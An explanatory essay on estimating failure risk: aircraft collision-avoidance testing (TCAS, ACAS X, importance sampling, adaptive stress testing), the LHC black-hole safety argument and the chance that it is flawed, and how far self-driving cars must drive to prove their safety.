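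Unlike an accident rate, the risk ratio can be calculated without knowing how often encounters happen. That frequency appears in both probabilities and cancels, as the frequency of power cuts did when inspectors compared a nuclear plant with and without a broken generator. But the ratio still depends on the mix of encounters, and it will be too low if the model contains too high a proportion of encounters that the system handles well.

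Flight tests cannot measure the ratio directly, because the test pilots must stay a safe distance apart. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two major tests, mainly to check the simulator, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find faults. The designers spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the logic. Such tuning can fit a system to quirks of the model as well as to real traffic, so the final test should use encounters the designers did not use for tuning. Outside groups often run their own evaluations before the standards committees approve a system, which gives some protection.

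### Importance sampling

Near collisions can be rare even in simulation. If one happened in every billion encounters, analysts would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate the probability reliably. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed. Analysts simulate dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would produce them, then give each of those results a smaller weight to compensate.

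Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x under the encounter model, and q(x) its probability under the distribution that the analyst actually samples from. Each simulated encounter has the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and after N encounters the estimated probability of a near collision is

(1/N) × the sum of w(x) over all encounters that ended in a near collision.

On average, this estimate equals the true probability under the encounter model if the analyst's distribution can produce every encounter that might end badly.

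Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves a sudden climb, that a tenth of these end in a near collision, and that no other encounters do. The true probability of a near collision is then 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary simulations would most likely contain none. The analyst instead makes half of the simulated encounters sudden climbs and gives each climb a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 10,000 encounters, about 5,000 are sudden climbs and about 500 end in a near collision. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true probability. Its typical chance error is about 4%, and ordinary simulation would need some 50 million encounters to be as precise.

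Suppose that the analyst has overlooked a second danger. One encounter in 10,000 involves an aircraft that levels off unexpectedly, and half of these end in a near collision, which raises the true probability of a near collision from 1 to 6 in 100,000. But the analyst's distribution concentrates on sudden climbs and produces an unexpected level-off only once in a million encounters. If 200 analysts each ran 10,000 encounters from this distribution, about 199 of them would see no near collision from a level-off. They would still report about 1 in 100,000, which is six times too low, and still calculate a chance error of about 4%. The remaining analyst would see one such near collision, with a weight of 100, and report a probability of about 1 in 100, which is far too high, although the average of all 200 estimates would be about right.

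A common remedy is a defensive mixture, which Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. The analyst draws a fixed share of the encounters from the original model and the rest from the distribution that makes dangerous encounters more likely. If half come from the original model, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate.

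The analyst may still miss the second danger. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound on the failure probability that allows for this. In their test on a car's adaptive cruise control, the bound approached the true value faster than one from ordinary sampling. But it can be much weaker than the estimate. With a half-and-half mixture and 10,000 encounters, the bound cannot fall below about 1 in 400 at 99% confidence, even if no simulated encounter ends badly, because only the 5,000 encounters from the original model offer much protection against a danger the analyst has not thought of. By the zero-failure rule, 5,000 successes support an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,100.

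Another method, cross-entropy, adjusts the sampling distribution after each round of simulations, based on the results. The analyst doesn't have to guess which encounters are dangerous, but the method may concentrate on the kinds of failure it has already found and undersample others.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Designers also want to know how their system fails so they can fix it. They can set up difficult encounters by hand, but nobody can think of them all. Adaptive stress testing automates the search for these encounters with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best.

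*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how researchers applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X in simulations with two or three aircraft in the same airspace. Some elements of the simulation are random, such as sensor errors and pilot behaviour. The search program chooses the seeds for the random number generators, which determine what happens at each step. It searches for a near collision, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of what happened. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near collision gets the highest total reward. For example, a failure that needs three events with a probability of 1 in 100 each (1 in a million together) scores higher than one that needs ten events with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 10 billion together).

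*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while designers could still change the system. Other researchers have since extended it to self-driving cars and language models.

The search does not measure how often the system fails. Suppose the most likely failure is a sequence with a probability of 1 in a billion, and the search finds it. If a million other sequences also end in a near collision, and each is a tenth as probable, the total probability of failure is about 1 in 10,000. The number of failures found does not measure the failure rate either, because the program looks for failures and may find a hundred only because it searched for a long time. If it finds none, the system may be excellent or the search may be poor, as when a red team fails to break a safeguard. If the simulator is realistic, finding a failure can refute a claim that the system never fails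 in that way.

### What the risk ratio takes for granted

The 62-fold reduction assumes that both aircraft have TCAS, that their pilots obey it and that nothing prevents it from issuing advisories. The following table starts from the published factors and relaxes one of these assumptions at a time. The percentages are shares of the encounters that would be near collisions without TCAS.

| Situation | Risk ratio | Reduction in risk |
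|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and all pilots obey | 0.016 | 62-fold |
| In 10% of encounters, only one aircraft has TCAS | 0.027 | 37-fold |
| Each pilot independently ignores 1 advisory in 10 | 0.046 | 22-fold |
| In 5% of encounters, TCAS cannot issue advisories | 0.065 | 15-fold |

The third row is calculated as if an aircraft whose pilots ignore an advisory had no TCAS. This is too optimistic if the pilots do the opposite of the advisory, because the other aircraft's pilots are relying on them to obey it.

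On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, both equipped with TCAS II, were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend, but its TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS issued an instruction to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Katz and colleagues identify TCAS's fixed logic as one factor, because it can perform poorly when aircraft behave very differently from its assumptions.

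A simulation in which every pilot obeys resolution advisories cannot produce an accident in which a pilot follows a controller's conflicting instruction instead, however many encounters the analysts run. The analysts would need to include controllers who give such instructions and estimate how often pilots follow them. Pilots' procedures now give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know it is responding to an advisory. These rules make it more accurate to assume that pilots obey advisories, but they do not guarantee that every pilot will.

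How quickly pilots respond also matters. TCAS II assumes a delay of five seconds, whereas the model used to design ACAS X treats the delay as random, with the same chance of a response in each second. If the average delay in such a model is five seconds, about one pilot in ten takes more than ten seconds to respond. An advisory that works with a five-second delay may come too late for these slower pilots.

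Pilots receive resolution advisories far more often than they collide. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast every advisory, and regulators and researchers collect these broadcasts together with the tracks of nearby aircraft. They can then compare the modeled pilots' responses with those of real pilots.

Airspace also changes after analysts record it. TCAS reflects the traffic and aircraft of the 1990s, and it issued more needless alerts as traffic grew denser. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds many of the encounter models, has revised them several times. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) cites versions dating back to 2008.

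New kinds of aircraft have no radar history, so modellers have to rely on expert knowledge. Analysts can also write encounters for a particular purpose. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a set built to test whether a hovering aircraft can avoid others that are passing, landing or taking off. Such a set can reveal that a system performs badly around hovering aircraft, but its risk ratio applies to real traffic only if the encounters occur in realistic proportions. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger avoidance manoeuvres may be unsuitable for testing a system designed to keep aircraft farther apart.

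### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River while approaching to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the world's first mid-air collision of a jet transport in nine years.

In the DCA midair collision, the jet had TCAS II but the helicopter did not. About 20 seconds before impact, TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"), but the airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II suppresses them below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Investigators concluded that TCAS worked as designed but could not prevent the collision because of these limits (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final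 Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). If pilots do not manoeuvre on traffic advisories, TCAS has a risk ratio of 1 for a landing aircraft below 900 feet.

The last row of the table shows how an average can hide such a gap. The 5% of encounters in which TCAS cannot issue advisories account for about three-quarters of the remaining near collisions. The overall reduction is still 15-fold, but that figure overstates the protection for aircraft flying where the gap is.

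Other protections were also weak in this gap. Controllers at the airport relied mainly on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them, which is difficult at night against city lights. A helicopter following the charted route along the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching the runway the jet was using. That is less than the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision in the simulations. Just as difficult demands can make two programs fail together, the situations in which pilots were least likely to see each other were also ones in which TCAS could not issue avoidance instructions.

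The danger was visible in ordinary traffic data, without an encounter model. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airliners and helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. These counts describe the local traffic much better than a national average would.

TCAS II has its altitude limits because early versions issued needless advisories to landing aircraft when others were waiting on the ground to take off. Newer transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude, can also report whether the aircraft is on the ground, which could prevent many of these advisories. But the NTSB found that nobody had lowered the limits.

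For the investigation, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varying sensor errors:

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| A draft version of ACAS X for helicopters on the helicopter, with the jet unchanged | More than 50% |

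ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier with its standard settings. But it has the same altitude limits as TCAS II, so despite its better risk ratio, it would not have issued a resolution advisory, the instruction to climb or descend, in this encounter.

These simulations assume that the pilots obey every resolution advisory within five seconds. They also cover only one encounter, so they cannot show whether lower limits would make flying safer overall. Lower limits might give pilots more needless advisories during landing, when they are busy and close to the ground. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA study whether it can safely lower the limits for ACAS Xa. It also recommended that the FAA require the system on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

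## The Large Hadron Collider: when the safety argument may be wrong

Investigators could replay the collision over the Potomac and recommend changes, but nobody could do this after an accident that destroyed the Earth. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some critics feared it might cause such an accident. The European laboratory CERN uses the LHC to collide beams of protons at nearly the speed of light in a ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva.

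The critics worried mainly about microscopic black holes, which might sink into the Earth and consume it. Physicists had also discussed two other dangers. A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that includes quarks heavier than those in ordinary nuclei, might convert everything it touched into more strangelets. And if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path.

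According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published any probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### Nature's own collisions

The main argument for safety is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already cause collisions like the LHC's without destroying the Earth. They hit the Earth constantly, and some have far more energy than the LHC's protons. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report for CERN, estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors over the detector's planned life. By this count, the equivalent of the LHC's whole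 programme has already happened about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

This is a zero-failure calculation. At 99% confidence, 100,000 programmes without a disaster put an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the probability that one more would cause a disaster. That would be a poor guarantee when everyone's life is at stake. The Sun's survival would lower the bound to about 1 in 200 million, and the survival of the stars would make it negligible.

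As with software tests, the cosmic-ray collisions have to be representative of the LHC's, and someone has to be able to notice a failure. Both conditions raise problems for the cosmic-ray argument.

### Slow black holes and dense stars

A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and may leave the Earth before doing any harm. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so a few of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines whether this difference matters for black holes.

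They first explain why the danger is unlikely to arise. The LHC could make a black hole only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a quantum process that nobody has observed directly. Even if black holes did not evaporate, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Electric forces would then stop the ones made by cosmic rays inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays.

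The remaining danger is a black hole that is stable but has somehow lost its charge. The known process for losing charge relies on much the same quantum physics as evaporation, so it would be odd for a black hole to lose its charge but not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano consider the possibility anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would hit very little on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it.

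A black hole made by cosmic rays could be stopped by a white dwarf, a burnt-out star that packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. How fast the black hole would then grow depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance is. Where Giddings and Mangano are unsure of a quantity, they choose the least favourable value, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

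Neutron stars are denser still, but their strong magnetic fields keep most cosmic rays away. Some neutron stars orbit an ordinary star, though, and cosmic rays that hit this companion can create neutral black holes, which the magnetic field cannot deflect from the neutron star. Giddings and Mangano treat this argument only as additional support, because it depends on how many cosmic rays are protons and how many are heavier nuclei.

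*The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the safety argument ultimately depends on eight white dwarfs. The stars had to be heavy, old and only weakly magnetic. Their estimated ages range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, and astronomers disagreed about the mass of the oldest. *The Black Hole Case* also notes that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, whereas its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays. The later argument was meant to hold even if the earlier one failed, which is a good reason for adding it, though a critic could suspect that CERN settled on the conclusion first and then looked for arguments.

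### What survivors can learn from survival

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explains a further weakness of the Earth's own survival as evidence. Observers can exist only on planets that no catastrophe has destroyed, so everyone who checks will find that their own planet has survived, however common such catastrophes are.

By one argument, the Earth's survival is not evidence of how often natural catastrophes destroy planets like it. Suppose they destroy such a planet once in 10 billion years on average, or once in 100 million. The chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years is 64% at the lower rate and about 3 in 10²⁰ at the higher one. But the visible universe has about 10²² stars, and if each had one such planet, around 300 planets would survive even at the higher rate. Any observers on them would see just what people see on Earth.

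*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to the record of past catastrophes on Earth. For example, that record cannot contain a recent asteroid impact large enough to have prevented humans from evolving, so such impacts may look rarer than they are. Ordinary accident records have a milder form of this problem, since only pilots who survive a dangerous encounter can report how they escaped.

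The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction people could have survived and observed. Tegmark and Bostrom point to the other planets of the solar system, none of which has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. They also mention stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs are evidence of this kind too, because people would still be here to notice if they were missing.

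This remedy doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy anything before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached their region. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. A safety report for an American collider estimates that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Combining this with their own bound, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

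The physicist Adrian Kent disputed both steps. His *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* explains that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about dangers that can destroy a planet only after it has formed. A planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to survive its first few billion years. The argument does work for vacuum decay, because that would prevent planets from forming later in the same region. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

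Kent's second objection is that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the American report supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000. He thinks the bound holds only if the chance that those assumptions are right is small compared with one in a trillion. That seems too strict, because a 1% chance would only double the average bound, to two in a trillion. But he is right that someone has to estimate that chance.

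### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's objections show that a tiny probability can depend on an argument with mistakes in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, build this possibility into the calculation. When a report gives a probability of disaster, they argue, it is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. The total is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

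Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion risk of disaster. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had calculated a risk of 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference.

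Doubt about an argument can in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Mangano's estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ makes the first term so small that only the second matters.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC, counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. They grant that the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument might be as low as 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster if there is a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without a further argument, and conclude that CERN's report should not end the safety assessment.

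### Errors in theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues start with retracted papers to estimate how often scientific arguments fail. In a large biomedical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physics may differ from medicine.

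They then divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

Calculations are the easiest part to check against data. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and consider 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. Software can also contain errors. A widely used search routine in Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

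Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers, leading experts who knew how much was at stake, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

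As an example of a failure of theory, Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. No one at the time knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Checking his arithmetic or adding detail to his model would not have revealed the problem.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States in 2000, physicists calculated that its chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument had ignored observer selection.

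### The same bound for engineered systems

Engineers can use the same formula for systems whose failures are less final. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), an assessor has confidence p that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most q, the claimed figure. If the claim is wrong, the assessor is still sure that the pfd is no worse than some higher figure, Q. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

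p × q + (1 − p) × Q

With a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence and a fallback of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

| Claimed pfd | Confidence in the claim | Fallback if the claim is wrong | Bound for the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
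| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Making the claim a million times stricter, from one in a million to one in a trillion, lowers the bound by only about a tenth. Reducing the doubt or the fallback figure by a factor of ten lowers it tenfold. A developer with limited time should therefore look for mistakes in the safety argument or limit the damage they could do. The worst-case calculation by Bloomfield and colleagues is the special case in which the fallback is certain failure.

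Bishop and colleagues give the 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments. They say that regulators already allow for errors in initial claims by monitoring new systems and introducing them in small numbers, but that the official figures do not include this doubt. Failure-free operation can gradually lower the bound for an aircraft but, by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, not for the destruction of the Earth, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

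### Doubts about the numbers

Both formulas follow from the rules of probability, so any disagreement must be about the inputs. There is no natural population of safety arguments in which to count flaws. Retracted medical papers, drug doses and past collider reports suggest different rates, and none is obviously the right comparison. By the zero-failure rule, we would have to check 46,000 arguments like CERN's and find no serious flaw in any of them to show that fewer than one in 10,000 has one.

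Ord and colleagues admit that it is even harder to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The mistake in RHIC's safety argument did not make the collider dangerous, and the repaired argument still gave a very low risk. The estimate therefore has to come from whatever else people know about the danger, which may be very little.

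This leaves room for invented numbers. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises the more general habit of giving an implausible claim a small but significant probability without new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to make it important. This objection applies to a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flawed argument leads to the end of the world, but also to a chance of one in a trillion, and deciding to run the collider implies that the chance is acceptably low.

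The bound may also be too weak to help anyone decide. If an assessor allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, and cannot rule out that a flaw would make disaster certain, the upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth is 1 in 10,000. Few people would accept a risk that high or believe that the real risk was that high. The same figure would apply to any new experiment with an equally careful safety report.

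Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it is less clear what to say when physicists can describe how an experiment might cause a disaster but consider that disaster nearly impossible.

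They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the revised figure of one in a million is right. The weighted average is about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

Engineers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case, which assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. According to Rushby (2017), they examined 12 proposals and got implausible results by altering the proposers' own examples. For example, a method that averaged the confidence in ten pieces of evidence would give 90% if nine were perfect and the tenth, which the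 whole case depended on, was worthless.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer, instead of an experiment or a historical study. The bound used by Bishop and colleagues is much simpler and cannot go wrong in the same way, but a regulator who enters 99% has no more proof that 99% is right. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. That would take a lot of data, since they would need about 460 claims without an error to be 99% confident that fewer than 1 claim in 100 is wrong.

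### Arguments with different weak points

Even without precise numbers, a second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. As with testing and proof for reactor software, the benefit is smaller if the two share weaknesses, but it need not disappear. Suppose the first argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the second has a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed whenever the first is. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 20,000, which is 20 times lower than the chance that the first is flawed.

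Bishop and colleagues recommend a chain of fallback claims for the same reason. In their example, the assessor is 99% confident that, if the claim of one in a billion is wrong, the pfd is still below 1 in 100,000. Adding this fallback claim lowers the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5 million.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for backing up each safety argument with another. If black holes do not evaporate, their electric charge should still stop them in the Earth or the Sun. If they also lose their charge, the safety case relies on calculations of their growth and on the survival of white dwarfs. These arguments do not fail independently, because if black holes never evaporate, physicists have misunderstood something basic and might also be wrong about how black holes grow. Giddings and Mangano reduce this danger by basing the growth calculations on what happens far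 outside the black hole, where it acts only through its gravity and the relevant physics is well tested.

The LHC's detectors have since found no sign of microscopic black holes, which would have shown up as sprays of particles if they evaporated as expected. Observer selection does not bias this evidence, because people would have survived to see black holes that evaporated harmlessly. The result makes it less likely that the LHC can create black holes at all, although it does not rule out black holes too rare or too heavy for the searches so far to detect.

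Ord and colleagues also recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations and that a team of critics try to show that the danger is real. CERN's review was only partly independent, because Mangano co-wrote both the white-dwarf paper and the safety report that relied on it. A mistake he missed in the first could easily have passed into the second.

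## Self-driving cars: road miles, prior confidence and simulation

Car crashes, unlike collider catastrophes, happen often enough for their rate to be measured. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. A self-driving car company can therefore aim for a known rate. Showing that its cars meet that rate is harder, because 100 million miles is a very long way for a test fleet. Google's self-driving cars covered only 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015.

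### The RAND calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. They began with the zero-failure calculation, counting miles instead of demands. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers', a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death.

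A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance.

It takes much longer to show a modest improvement. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, it would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers, and a test of that length would miss the difference half the time. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars more than 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

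Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

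These distances are minimums because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rates as exactly known. But many drivers never report minor crashes, and the death rate had been falling, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence as well.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since driven almost as far as the first of these distances. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They drove about 51 million of those miles in the last three months, or roughly 4 million a week, about ten times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet.

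Waymo compares its crashes with the number that local human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only three serious crashes. If the human figure is right, the reduction is at least 86% at 95% confidence.

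The human crash rate is harder to estimate. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has also compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Companies have to report even slight contact between a driverless car and anything else, so the researchers counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. These made up 22% of 736 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis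 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

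Many of the remaining crashes could hardly have been prevented by better software. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag during a six-month period. The Waymo was stationary in 24 of them, and a vehicle hit it from behind in another seven.

Critics have objected that average human drivers are an easy standard, since they include distracted people and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has partly answered this with claims data from 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.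 The comparison still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person.

### Deaths and freeways

The record is much weaker on deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare them separately. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo's figures exclude the Dallas crash, which happened in August 2026, after the period they cover and in a city they don't include, so there were at least two deaths in the 271 million miles. The true number is probably not much higher, because Waymo counts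 only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Two deaths in 271 million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. After three deaths, Waymo would need a total of about 710 million miles, with no further deaths, to show that its rate is below the human one. At its recent pace, it would reach that total around mid-2028.

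The result also depends on which deaths count. If only deaths caused by the software count, and there have been none, then 271 million miles support a rate below 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's target of 1.09. But the human rate should then also exclude deaths the driver didn't cause, such as when a pedestrian steps out without looking, so the fair target would be somewhat lower.

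Comparing the national death rate with a rate based on every death in crashes involving Waymo cars is unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. The national rate is calculated the first way and the Waymo rate the second. Waymo's own comparisons avoid this problem by counting vehicles in crashes for both groups.

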